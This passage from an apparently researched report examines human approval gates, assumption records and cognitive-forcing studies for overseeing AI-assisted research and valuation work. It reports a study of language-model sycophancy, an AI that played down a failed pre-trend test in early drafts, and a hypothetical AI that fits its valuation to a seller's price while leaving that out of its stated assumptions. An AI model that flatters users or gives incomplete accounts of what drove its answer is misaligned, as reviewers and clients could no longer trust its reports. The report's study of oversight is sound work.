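Zhu and colleagues used 80 follow-up runs to separate the effects of the gates from those of the deterministic code. They switched each feature on and off independently, using the two modern Chinese surveys, with 20 runs for each combination.

| Failures | With gates | Without gates |
|---|---|---|
| With deterministic code | 4 of 20 (20%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Without deterministic code | 9 of 20 (45%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
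| **Both rows together** | **13 of 40 (32.5%)** | **21 of 40 (52.5%)** |

Overall, runs with gates failed 20 percentage points less often. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.11, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about one time in nine if the gates had no effect. An approximate 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 1 point worse with gates to 41 points better. The gates' own effect is therefore not clearly distinguishable from chance, although a substantial benefit is quite possible. The experiment would have needed about 95 runs on each side, instead of 40, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

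The evidence for deterministic code is stronger. Of the 40 runs with it, 11 failed, compared with 23 of the 40 without it (*p* ≈ 0.012). On these estimates, deterministic code accounts for about 30 of the 50 percentage points between the best and worst combinations, and the gates account for about 20. The containment rule probably makes the gates look more effective here too, because only runs with gates could avoid a failure by withholding the study.

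Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the two features reinforce each other. Removing both raised the failure rate by 50 percentage points, 10 more than the combined increase from removing each alone (15 and 25). They rightly call this finding exploratory, since the extra 10 points amount to two runs out of 20.

The follow-up's larger limitation for a firm deciding where to put a gate is that it switched all three gates on or off together. The firm can't tell from it whether the effect came from the question, method or publication gate, or whether hiding the results helped. Zhu and colleagues also didn't measure how long the researchers spent at the gates or what they looked at.

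### A study that only the last gate stopped

In one HLER run, the research question was whether China's New Rural Cooperative Medical Scheme, a public health insurance programme, reduced inflammation. The system proposed comparing rural residents, who could join the scheme, with urban residents before and after its 2006 rollout. The study passed the question gate because the question was worthwhile and a blood test measured the outcome objectively.

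The comparison works only if inflammation in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the scheme. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the trends were parallel before the scheme began. At the identification stage, the deterministic code found a large difference in these earlier trends, with a *t*-statistic of −4, far beyond what chance would normally produce.

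The study continued anyway. In its early drafts, the AI played down the problem and treated smaller, selected samples as a possible fix. In later rounds of review, the AI treated the problem as more serious, and the researcher refused to approve the study at the publication gate because its estimates couldn't show cause and effect. Zhu and colleagues count this as successful containment.

The last gate worked, but the decisive evidence existed much earlier. The account doesn't explain why the study passed the method gate. It would be better to show the reviewer the test of earlier trends at that gate, while still hiding the scheme's estimated effect, and to have a written rule that a clear failure blocks the study. She would then have the evidence she needs without knowing whether the result is exciting. Some flaws will still appear only in the results, so a final gate is also worth keeping.

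A late review can also save part of a study. In another run, on urban health insurance and outpatient spending, people tended to change insurance when they retired, and poor health may have led them to retire. Rewriting could not fix this problem, so the final paper dropped the claim that insurance caused the spending and described only an association.

### A formula for effort at the gate

Zhu and colleagues also offer a formula for dividing a researcher's attention between a gate on one block of work and general oversight of the whole project:

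*λ** = (1/*ψ*A) · log(*χ*·*n*·*ψ*A/*ψ*Z).

The symbols have these meanings:

- *λ** is the best share of the researcher's effort to spend at the gate, with the rest going to general oversight.
- *ψ*A is the productivity of effort at the gate.
- *ψ*Z is the productivity of general oversight.
- *n* is the number of candidate outputs that the AI produces for the block, such as alternative questions.
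- *χ* describes how the candidates' quality varies. A high value means that they are all of similar quality, and a low value means that a few are much better than the rest.

The formula comes from an assumed equation for the quality *Q* of the work:

log *Q* = log *G* + *ψ*Z·(1 − *λ*) − *χ*·*n*·e^(−*ψ*A·*λ*).

Here *G* is the quality the AI would reach before any oversight or coordination problems. The middle term is the benefit of general oversight. The last term is the burden of sorting and combining the candidates, which only effort at the gate can reduce. The best division of effort is the point where moving a little more to the gate reduces this burden by exactly as much as it reduces the benefit of general oversight. Solving that condition for *λ* gives the formula.

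With the invented values *χ* = 2, *ψ*A = 3 and *ψ*Z = 2, the researcher should spend about 37 per cent of her effort at the gate if there is one candidate, and about 90 per cent if there are five. For ten candidates the formula gives 113 per cent, so she should spend all her effort there. If *χ*·*n*·*ψ*A is no greater than *ψ*Z, the best share is zero and the block needs no gate of its own.

None of this comes from the experiment, which did not measure any of the four quantities or vary how researchers divided their effort. In the equation, the burden grows with the number of candidates and only the gate reduces it, so more candidates call for more effort at the gate. The burden is also heavier when candidates are similar in quality, although a reviewer might find it easier to choose among them because a poor choice would matter little.

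The model gives no reason to put more effort into the gate for unfamiliar data either, because familiarity affects *G*, which drops out of the formula. Zhu and colleagues predict that the same oversight will prevent more failures on unfamiliar data, because more of that work lies just below the acceptable standard. But if the data are so unfamiliar that the work falls far below the standard, oversight may not raise it enough, and the benefit could shrink. The results from the Qing registers are compatible with this prediction, but a firm can't use them to decide how much of a reviewer's day to spend at each gate.

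## What an assumption record contains and how it is filled

A valuer who approves a method before seeing its results needs to know what the method assumes. She can learn this from an assumption record if its writer knew which statements belong there and found the assumptions the draft leaves unstated.

### What counts as an assumption

Facts, estimates, preferences and choices of method all look like assumptions at times, and each has a borderline form that belongs in the record.

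Marshall's *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (2011) says that US military planning doctrine defines a fact as information known to be true, such as the verified position of a force, and an assumption as a supposition. But some suppositions look like facts. *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), a RAND report for the US Army by Dewar, Builder and colleagues, classes the statement "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" as a judgement because the figure comes from indirect measurement. A seller's count of "active customers" also looks like a fact, but it depends on how the seller defines "active".

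An estimate is a figure worked out from evidence, usually with a margin of error. An industry's average growth of 3 per cent over the past twenty years is an estimate. If the AI uses that figure to forecast future growth, it also assumes that the industry will keep growing as before, and the record should include that assumption as well as the number.

An assumption, unlike a preference, can be true or false. A client who wants a return of 9 per cent is stating a preference, and the valuer can use it without checking it. But if the AI uses 9 per cent because it supposes that investors in similar companies require that much, the figure is an assumption that somebody can check against the market.

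Choosing a method brings in assumptions that may be false, even though the choice itself can't be. The constant-growth formula, a common way to value a company, assumes that cash flow will grow at one rate forever. An analyst could truthfully write "we used the constant-growth formula" about a company whose only patent expires in six years, but the valuation would rest on a false assumption.

Dewar and colleagues count any assertion about the future that underlies a plan as an assumption. They deliberately leave its truth out of the definition, which avoids long arguments about whether a statement is a fact or a judgement. A firm could use the same rule to draft its list, then remove the assumptions that the work has established.

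### The fields of a record

Suppose the draft assumes long-run growth of 3 per cent and the client can buy the company for 150 million. A complete entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the growth rate |
|---|---|
| Statement | After next year, cash flow grows by 3 per cent a year for ever |
| Introduced by | The AI, which copied it from the seller's forecast |
| Evidence | None that is independent of the seller |
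| Effect if false | At 2 per cent, the company is worth less than the asking price |
| Check | Compare with the long-run growth of similar companies |
| Owner | The valuer, before the report goes to the client |
| Sign that it has failed | The industry grows by less than 2 per cent a year for two years |

The statement has to be precise enough to be proved false, and "growth will remain healthy" is too vague for that. The next field records who introduced the assumption, which may be the AI, the client, a data supplier or the valuer, because people challenge these sources to different degrees. Dewar and colleagues divide explicit assumptions into those a superior imposes and those the planners choose, and implicit ones into those nobody has recognised and those people suppress. For example, a firm might suppress the assumption that the founder will stay after the sale if everyone doubts it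 and nobody wants to say so.

For the evidence field, IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check* gives three labels from an intelligence textbook: supported, uncertain and unsupported. If the AI chooses the label, the reviewer still needs to see the evidence behind it.

The last field keeps the record useful after approval. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) recommends periodic reviews to stop assumptions and weak judgements from "becoming fact over time". Without these reviews, a growth rate that one valuer marked as uncertain could appear in another report a year later as the firm's established figure.

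### Assumption-based planning

RAND developed assumption-based planning around 1990 to help the US Army plan up to thirty years ahead. The usual approach extended current trends into a most likely future, which became a poor guide when the Cold War ended. Dewar and colleagues started from an existing plan instead and asked what it took for granted. Their method has five steps:

1. Identify the important assumptions behind the plan.
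2. Identify those that a plausible event could overturn within the planning period.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption is weakening.
4. Define shaping actions, which help to keep an assumption true or, if its failure would be welcome, help to bring that about.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

In the company sale, the buyer could make the purchase conditional on a new contract with the largest customer, which would be a shaping action. Paying part of the price only if the company later meets a growth target would be a hedging action. A signpost has to be unambiguous and hard to falsify, so the buyer shouldn't rely only on sales figures that the seller compiles.

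The implicit assumptions proved the most valuable to find. The planners identified 23 assumptions in the Army's draft doctrine, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. Of the nine examples they published, they judged only the implicit ones arguably important. One of these was that American long-range weapons would be militarily effective.

To find such assumptions, Dewar and colleagues look for statements that reflect a choice and ask what would have to be true of the world for that choice to be right. "We will stress offensive operations" is more useful than "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" because an army might sensibly have stressed defence, while hardly anyone would choose the opposite of the second statement. The valuer could likewise ask why the AI averaged profits over three years instead of ten. It might have assumed that a recent price rise was permanent.

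In his 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar recommends that planners show outsiders their list of assumptions with the note "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which invites them to add something that seems obvious to them. He also describes a manufacturer whose plans seemed to assume that the economy would keep booming. The head of planning was taken aback when Dewar's team pointed this out in late 2000, and the market turned before the company had fully prepared. The story shows that experienced planners can overlook a very large assumption, but it comes from the method's developer and doesn't show that the warning helped the company. Dewar and colleagues had already conceded that no short-term result could prove that a planning method works.

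### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts developed a similar practice. According to a *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023), a senior CIA manager named MacEachin promoted "linchpin analysis", which required analysts to spell out the assumptions underlying an argument. After the later intelligence failure over Iraq's supposed weapons, an official commission concluded that analysts had been "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions", as quoted in a RAND report on intelligence analysis.

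The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* presents techniques for dealing with fixed mindsets and incomplete information. One of them, the key assumptions check, has four steps, which a page titled *Key Assumptions Check* summarises as follows:

1. Write down the current conclusion where everyone can see it.
2. State every premise, spoken or unspoken, that must be true for the conclusion to hold.
3. Ask of each premise why it must be true and whether it holds under all conditions.
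4. Keep only the premises that must be true, and consider what information would disprove them.

When an important premise remains doubtful, the US Army's intelligence manual *ATP 2-33.4* (2020) suggests a "what if?" analysis. Analysts suppose that an unwelcome event has already happened and work backwards to explain how. For the valuation, they might suppose that growth fell to 1 per cent and look for the most believable cause. This may be easier than judging whether a confident forecast could be wrong.

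RAND's method focuses on what could change during the life of a plan, whereas a key assumptions check also covers premises that may already be false. A company sale needs both, because the seller may have overstated last year's profits and the industry may slow down next year. Artner, Girven and Bruce wrote in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2017) that these techniques had received "little systematic evaluation".

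A question can also contain an assumption. The Defense Intelligence Agency gives the example "When China launches rockets into Taiwan, will the Taiwanese government collapse?" Someone who answers yes or no has already assumed that the attack will happen. The record should therefore cover the client's request as well as the AI's draft.

### Testing whether an assumption is load-bearing

Dewar and colleagues call an assumption important if negating it would significantly change the plan. Dewar later replaced "important" with "load-bearing". An assumption can be unimportant by this test even if people care a lot about its subject. For example, the Army had spent heavily on preparing to fight alongside allies, but the assumption that it would do so was unimportant because its operations would have stayed the same if it had fought alone.

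The valuation shows how to apply the test to numbers. The constant-growth formula is

value = *C* / (*r* − *g*),

where *C* is next year's cash flow, *r* is the annual return that investors require and *g* is the annual growth rate of the cash flow after that. It adds up the present value of every future payment, *C*/(1 + *r*) + *C*(1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*)² and so on, and it works only if *r* is greater than *g*. Because *g* applies for ever, it has to be far lower than the 8 per cent that the AI's earlier draft used for a few years of revenue. With a cash flow of 10 million, the formula gives these values:

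| Required return *r* | Growth *g* | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 2% | 142.9 million |
| 9% | 3% | 166.7 million |
| 8% | 3% | 200.0 million |

If the draft uses 9 and 3 per cent, the company appears to be worth 166.7 million and the client should be willing to pay 150 million. The valuer then negates the growth assumption. "Growth is not 3 per cent" is too vague to calculate with, so the valuer has to choose a plausible alternative. At 2 per cent the value drops to 142.9 million and the client should refuse, which makes the growth rate a load-bearing assumption.

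An assumption that the office lease will renew at the same rent fails the test. If the rent rose by 100,000 a year, cash flow would be 9.9 million and the value 165 million, still well above the asking price. Whether an assumption is load-bearing also depends on the decision. If the client could buy the company for 120 million, the difference between 2 and 3 per cent growth wouldn't matter either.

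The valuer can also calculate the growth rate at which the decision changes. For an asking price *P*, it is

*g** = *r* − *C*/*P*.

With a required return of 9 per cent and a price of 150 million, *g** is about 2.3 per cent. She has to judge whether growth might be below that. The client would buy at either 2.8 or 3.1 per cent, so she doesn't have to establish which it will be.

Negating one assumption at a time can miss errors that change the decision only in combination. Suppose the draft values a company at 200 million, using a required return of 8 per cent and growth of 3 per cent. If the required return should be 9 per cent, or if growth should be 2 per cent, the value falls to 166.7 million. Neither change alone would stop a purchase at 150 million, so neither assumption appears to affect the decision. If both are wrong, the company is worth 142.9 million and the client overpays. Assumptions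 that share a source, such as a seller's forecast, are especially likely to be wrong together, so the valuer should negate them as a group.

### Ranking a list that is too long

A serious plan can contain hundreds of assumptions. When there are too many to examine, Dewar and colleagues advise raising the threshold for importance, so that an assumption stays only if its failure would force a larger change. They prefer to include too many at first, because the next step removes assumptions that no plausible event could overturn. They also want the leadership to approve any cuts, since dropping an assumption removes options the planners would otherwise have considered. In a valuation firm, the AI therefore shouldn't shorten the list by itself.

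Importance and vulnerability still don't determine what to check first, because some checks are quick and others can't settle anything. A firm can estimate the expected saving per hour:

(chance that the assumption is wrong × saving if found in time × chance that the check finds it) / hours needed.

The values below are illustrative.

| Assumption | Chance it is wrong | Saving if found | Chance the check finds it | Hours | Expected saving per hour |
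|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller owns the main patent | 5% | 40 million | 95% | 2 | 950,000 |
| Long-run growth is 3 per cent | 25% | 20 million | 40% | 10 | 200,000 |
| The office lease renews on similar terms | 20% | 0.1 million | 90% | 1 | 18,000 |
| Tax law stays the same | 10% | 10 million | 5% | 10 | 5,000 |

The patent comes first even though it is the assumption least likely to be wrong, because a search of the register takes two hours and nearly always gives the answer. The growth rate is also well worth ten hours of research. Tax law comes last because research can reveal little about what a future government will do. A low rank doesn't mean the firm can ignore the assumption, since the buyer could still use the contract to hedge against a change in tax law.

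### Who fills in the record

An AI can list its own assumptions in seconds and apply the same template to every report. The list will probably include whatever such reports usually disclose. It may leave out a premise that came with the request, because the AI treated that premise as given. It also can't include a fact missing from the AI's files, such as a founder's plan to retire.

The AI can also ask before proceeding. This works well for a choice that only the client can make, such as whether to value the whole company or a minority stake. Asking is worthwhile when

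*q* × *W* > *a*,

where *q* is the chance that the AI's guess is wrong, *W* the cost of redoing the work and *a* the cost of answering. With a 10 per cent chance of eight hours' rework, the expected loss is 48 minutes, so a two-minute question is cheap. If the AI is unsure about a heading that takes a minute to change, it should choose one and record the choice. Each question also interrupts the client, who may start answering carelessly, as reviewers do with approval requests. And the AI asks only where it detects a choice, so it would have no reason to ask about a growth rate that it copied without question.

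A professional who writes the record herself can include what she knows about the client and the industry, but she may have stopped noticing the assumptions she uses every day. Dewar observes that successful organisations bury their original assumptions in standard procedures, where they become hard to challenge. She should write her list before reading the AI's, so that the AI's list doesn't direct her attention. She can then start with the differences between the two lists.

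Finally, the workflow can pause until a person makes a particular choice. *pAI-Econ-claude* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that helps economists build theoretical models. After the AI drafts the basic elements of a model, the system stops until the researcher chooses an equilibrium concept, the rule that defines which outcomes of the model count as stable. The options include a competitive equilibrium, in which everybody takes prices as given, and a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own action.

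This choice determines the meaning of every later result, so a mistake can't be repaired by editing a sentence. Zhu and colleagues therefore make it the only modelling choice with an unconditional hard stop. A forced choice applies even when the AI is confident enough to skip a clarifying question, but it covers only choices that the designers foresaw. For example, a valuation firm could force its valuers to choose a source for the growth rate and still miss the assumption about the patent.

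### A false premise in the request

The system also has an assumption audit and nine gates where AI models look for specific faults. When a model finds one, the work pauses and the researcher decides what to do. A draft that passes a gate may still contain the fault, because the AI checking it could make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote it.

In one request, Zhu and colleagues asked for a model of how simpler nutrition labels affect what people buy, and planted an assumption by describing the US candy market as a monopoly. In an ordinary session, the AI accepted the premise and built a model with a single seller. In the full system, a fact check of the market classed the premise as false, and the researcher confirmed the correction before the AI built anything on it.

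In the new model, which had two competing firms, only a third of the shift towards healthier products remained once the firms adjusted their prices to the new labels, so a prediction that held prices fixed would be three times too large. The assumption audit also included a warning that the exact fraction depended on consumers' tastes being evenly spread, which later calculations confirmed. An AI can therefore write a useful "effect if false" entry as well as list the assumptions.

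Two evaluators, an AI model and an economist acquainted with the researchers, compared the papers from five tasks without knowing which system had produced them. Both preferred the full system's paper in four tasks, including this one. Average failure severity fell from 1.58 to 1.16 on a scale from 0 to 3. If the two systems were equally good, the full system would still win at least four of five comparisons about 19 per cent of the time. It also used 4.6 to 18 times as much of the AI subscription's usage allowance and received more expert help, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of recording assumptions.

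### Assumptions that a model states about its user

A list of assumptions could describe the argument well without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, April 2026) examined whether stated assumptions have any connection with what happens inside a model. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user too readily. The paper studied assumptions about the person asking, such as whether they want information or comfort.

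Cheng and colleagues asked models to describe the user in their own words and to score nine possible assumptions from 0 to 1. On personal questions such as "am I in the wrong?", "seeking validation" was the most common pair of words in the descriptions. This assumption was often mistaken. For a set of messages that hinted at a wish for reassurance, people judged that the writer wanted emotional support or validation 94 per cent of the time if another person was to answer, but 58 per cent of the time if an AI was. Stating the assumption gives the user a chance to correct it, though Cheng and colleagues didn't test what happens when users see the list of assumptions.

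To look inside the models, they trained linear probes. Such a probe predicts a stated score *y* from the numbers that represent a prompt within the model:

*y* ≈ *v* · *h* + *b*.

Here *h* is the list of internal numbers, *v* is a list of weights learned in training, and *b* is a constant. The probes explained on average 64 per cent of the variation in the scores for the larger of two Llama models and 50 per cent for the smaller. Adding "Assume the user is seeking emotional support" or the opposite instruction to a prompt moved the predicted scores as expected for 61 of the 63 probes.

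While the model wrote its answer, the researchers then replaced *h* with *h* + *αv*, using a positive *α* to strengthen an assumption and a negative *α* to weaken it. Strengthening assumptions such as "the user wants emotional support" made answers more validating, and weakening them had the opposite effect. Answer quality, as scored by another model, barely changed. Unexpectedly, strengthening "the user wants objectivity" made answers more evasive. The interventions had little effect on answers to factual questions or to medical questions that contained a false belief.

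This is evidence that stated assumptions can correspond to something in the model that affects its behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that a model can report on itself. Many of the probes predicted one model's stated scores from a different model's internal numbers, so both models may be responding to the same features of the prompt. The smaller Llama model's internal numbers fitted the larger model's stated scores better than its own. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may capture correlated features of language and that their results don't establish "a unique internal assumption state".

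Asking for the assumptions can also change the answer. When models scored their assumptions before replying, they sometimes became more sycophantic than when they replied directly. A firm could avoid this by asking for the list afterwards or in a separate session, but the model might then list assumptions that justify its answer rather than the ones it relied on. Nobody has tested which order works better for assumptions about a company or a legal case.

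### When the list omits what drove the answer

Suppose the seller's files mention an asking price of 150 million, and the AI adjusts its growth rate until its valuation is slightly higher. It then lists sensible, relevant assumptions about growth, tax and the required return, but doesn't mention the asking price. A reviewer who checks every line could become more confident in a figure that the AI had fitted to the seller's price. She is also unlikely to notice the omission, since people in the experiment on errors in moral reasoning noticed omissions much less often than contradictions.

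The objection doesn't defeat the record altogether, because a conclusion can depend on an assumption mathematically as well as through the assumption's influence on the AI. The value depends mathematically on growth, however the AI arrived at 3 per cent, and the valuer can confirm this without any insight into the model by changing the number in the spreadsheet. For calculations, the firm should therefore compile the list of assumptions from the formula's inputs instead of relying on the AI to list them. The asking price influenced the answer without being part of the calculation, so the spreadsheet can't reveal that influence.

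A controlled rerun might show whether the asking price influenced the AI's valuation. The firm could have the AI value the company ten times with the asking price in the files and ten times without it, each in a separate session. If the two sets of values differ by more than the normal variation between runs, the asking price is affecting the result. This test resembles the paired instructions in the sycophancy study, but it measures the answer itself. Someone still has to suspect the asking price before testing it, which is another reason to show the list to an outsider.

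Two lists written separately can also give a rough estimate of how many assumptions both missed. If the valuer lists 12 assumptions, the AI lists 15 and 9 appear on both, the estimated total is 12 × 15 / 9 = 20. Together they have found 18, so about two remain. This estimate is reliable only if being on one list doesn't make an assumption more likely to be on the other. In practice, both tend to find the obvious assumptions and miss the subtle ones, so the real number missing is probably higher.

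Even a relevant entry helps only if someone acts on it. In another task set by Zhu and colleagues, the system modelled why rural and urban children receive different amounts of education. Its records included an entry on the need to state assumptions about how ability is distributed. The finished paper still omitted a condition on that distribution that its main welfare claim required, and both evaluators preferred the paper from the ordinary AI session. A gate could have blocked the claim until the researcher added the condition or withdrew the claim.

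## Whether stating assumptions and reasons improves decisions

Suppose the valuer adds a line to the record before she signs: "growth of 3 per cent, no evidence independent of the seller". Writing it could help her notice a weakness she would otherwise have missed. She may also make a better decision, such as advising her client not to pay 150 million. And if the purchase goes wrong, the firm can use the record to find out what she knew and hold her to account.

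None of these guarantees the others. She could notice the doubtful rate and still sign, or fully document a bad decision. Studies of stating assumptions and reasons mostly measure what people notice. Fewer measure decisions, and very few measure accountability.

### The original cognitive forcing experiment

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a case themselves before they can accept an AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" can interrupt a doctor's first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They suspected that people form a general opinion of an AI's competence and rely on that opinion instead of weighing each explanation the AI gives.

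In an online study, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then a replacement low in carbohydrates and similar in flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten options. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four.

Each participant worked with two of six designs. One design gave no advice, and two showed the advice with an explanation straight away. The other three, called forcing designs, held the advice back until the participant had waited 30 seconds, answered alone, or clicked a button to ask for it, depending on the design.

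| Share of right answers | No AI | Advice at once | Advice held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Both choices, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64 per cent of the time if they saw the advice at once and 48 per cent if the design held it back. Holding the advice back therefore reduced overreliance, the acceptance of wrong AI advice. But people still did much worse on these meals than those who had no AI. On the complete decision, overreliance fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

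Forcing also left the overall number of right answers about the same. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, the table implies that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time with immediate advice and 67 per cent with delayed advice. People given delayed advice seem to have rejected some good advice along with the bad. By these rough figures, forcing increases the number of right answers only when more than about a fifth of the AI's advice is wrong.

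A firm may still gain from forcing when the AI is wrong much less often. If a missed error costs 5,000 and a false rejection costs 100, as in the payments example, the same changes would save money when more than about 0.5 per cent of proposals were wrong, ignoring the extra time. Nobody has shown that the changes found with meals would also occur with payments.

The 2021 experiment tested whether people decide better, but not whether stating assumptions helps them do so, because none of its three forcing designs asked for an assumption or a reason. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* mistakenly describes the experiment as asking people why the AI might be wrong. The three designs also performed about equally, so the results can't show whether answering first works better than waiting.

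### Who benefited, and who disliked it

Forcing helped people more if they enjoyed mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, these people got both choices right 11 per cent of the time with forcing, up from 2 per cent without it. Among people low in this trait, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, too small a change to rule out chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove, so the gap appeared only when both choices had to be right. These results give a firm no reason to expect that forcing will help its least engaged reviewers most.

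Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, though the average ratings support this only weakly. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but the differences in trust (3.72 against 3.91) and in wanting to use the system (3.62 against 3.78) were not statistically significant.

People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust the AI less and like the system less. This correlation is the stronger evidence that the extra effort put people off, but it doesn't establish this, because someone who has caught an AI making mistakes has a good reason to trust it less. It does suggest that user satisfaction is a poor measure of how well a gate works.

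### Later tests of cognitive forcing

Later work supports having people answer before they see the AI's recommendation. In the experiment with trainee teachers, those who did so were less susceptible to misleading advice. However, the pathology experts had also made their own estimates first, and the AI's suggestion still strongly influenced their final answers. In *An Experimental Comparison*, de Jong and colleagues (2025) instead reduced overreliance by showing only part of an explanation, so that people had to work out the rest.

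*An Experimental Comparison* comes closest to testing an assumption record at an approval gate. In five writing tasks, 214 people saw an AI's plan and the finished draft and rated how ready the work was. They then answered a prompt, rated the work again and wrote feedback. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

One group had to pick a step of the plan and identify an assumption the AI might have made, either by choosing from a short list or by writing their own. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both prompts, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". The prompts had no right or wrong answers, so people could continue without finding anything.

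People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but only the difference from the "what if" group was statistically significant. The comparison between the assumption prompt and no prompt, which matters most to a firm, was inconclusive. Adding the "what if" prompt to the assumption prompt brought no further benefit, although people rated the combination most helpful.

After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the result seemed to reverse. The odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumption prompt as with no prompt. This may be a labelling error. In the raw results, accuracy was highest with the assumption prompt, followed by both prompts together, no prompt, and the "what if" prompt, and it was lower on tasks with errors. The adjusted results reverse the whole order of the groups and the difference between tasks,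 which would happen if the statistical model had predicted inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback.

The assumption prompt clearly beat no prompt if the labels are wrong, but did harm if they are right. The assumption group also ended up with only 45 people, compared with 60 in the control group. Because the researchers assigned people in rotation, roughly a quarter or more of the assumption group must have dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more diligent. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether the prompt improves or harms decisions.

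Separate interviews with 12 people give better support for the claim about noticing. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. When prompted about assumptions, the participant went back to the plan and saw that the AI had assumed access to information the source didn't contain. Another participant realised that the plan favoured one stakeholder's perspective, although the task didn't call for that.

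Mitchell and colleagues cite this experiment when they recommend "reasoning probes", short questions at high-stakes moments such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Participants in the experiment guessed what the AI had assumed, but a reviewer answering a probe says what her own decision depends on. The two answers can differ, for example when a valuer relies on the AI having checked the seller's figures. The probes are a reasonable idea but still only a proposal.

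### Structured techniques in intelligence analysis

RAND's 2017 assessment of the structured techniques that intelligence analysts use included a small review of intelligence publications. The publications that used the techniques generally discussed a wider range of possible outcomes and implications. This is evidence about what analysts notice, and the difference may have come from the subject or the analyst rather than the techniques.

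Researchers have tested one of these techniques, the analysis of competing hypotheses, more rigorously. An analyst using it lists several explanations, marks how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and tries to eliminate explanations instead of confirming a favourite. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use this technique or to work as they liked. Those trained in the technique didn't follow all its steps. The researchers found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and it may have made judgements less consistent.

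In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), analysts who used the technique were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than the control group's. The researchers cut the average error by 61 per cent by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then averaging them across analysts. When a growth rate is uncertain, a firm might likewise gain more from averaging several valuers' independent estimates than from asking one valuer for a longer justification.

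These experiments provide no direct evidence on the key assumptions check, which doesn't compare rival explanations. The nearest test is the experiment with writing plans, but its participants were online workers, not analysts. The check's long use in intelligence shows that professionals find it practical, but not that it makes them more accurate.

### Premortems and considering the opposite

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has failed and looks for causes, much as in the Army's "what if?" analysis. Deborah Mitchell, Russo and Pennington studied the idea behind it in *Back to the Future* (1989). People gave more reasons for an event when told that it had definitely happened than when told that it might have. Whether they imagined the event in the past or the future mattered much less.

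These experiments counted the reasons people gave for future outcomes but didn't check whether the reasons were correct. They therefore don't support the 2007 claim by Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised premortems, that they showed a 30 per cent improvement in correctly identifying such reasons. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it. Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but it doesn't show that they went on to make better plans.

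The "what if" prompt in the writing experiment looks like a premortem, yet the people who used it accepted the most faulty drafts. This may be because the prompt directed them to the effects of a failed step instead of its causes. A valuer who works out what would happen if growth fell to 1 per cent learns that the company would be worth less, but not why growth might fall or whether the forecast is wrong.

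The evidence for considering the opposite bears more directly on actual judgement. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave research on the death penalty to people who already had strong views on it. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did little, but much of their bias disappeared when they were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

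Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tried a similar prompt on car experts who were valuing a used car. Hearing a high or low price first pulled the experts' valuations towards it, but less so when the researchers asked for arguments against that price. This result is the most relevant to the valuer because the experts were professionals and the prompt was about the specific price they had been given. It also suggests asking "why might 3 per cent be too high?", which is more specific than "what are you assuming?"

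### A professional framework for negotiators

*ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026) reports a negotiation experiment that tested prompts built into a whole piece of work instead of one question at the end. The 800 participants had 15 minutes to prepare for talks about food aid to a refugee camp. They represented an aid organisation and would face a militia commander who controlled access to the camp. They had 15 documents, some incomplete or contradictory, and afterwards answered questions about the case with their notes beside them.

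The researchers assigned people at random to one of four designs:

- The documents and a notepad, with no AI.
- The same materials with a chatbot.
- The chatbot and a completed AI analysis, organised by a framework that professional negotiators use.
- The chatbot and the same framework, empty at first, which the AI filled in as the conversation developed.

The framework covers each side's stated positions, underlying interests and what it can't concede, as well as points of agreement and conflict and possible packages. Two experienced negotiators wrote the scoring criteria, and an AI model applied them after the researchers compared its scores with the negotiators'.

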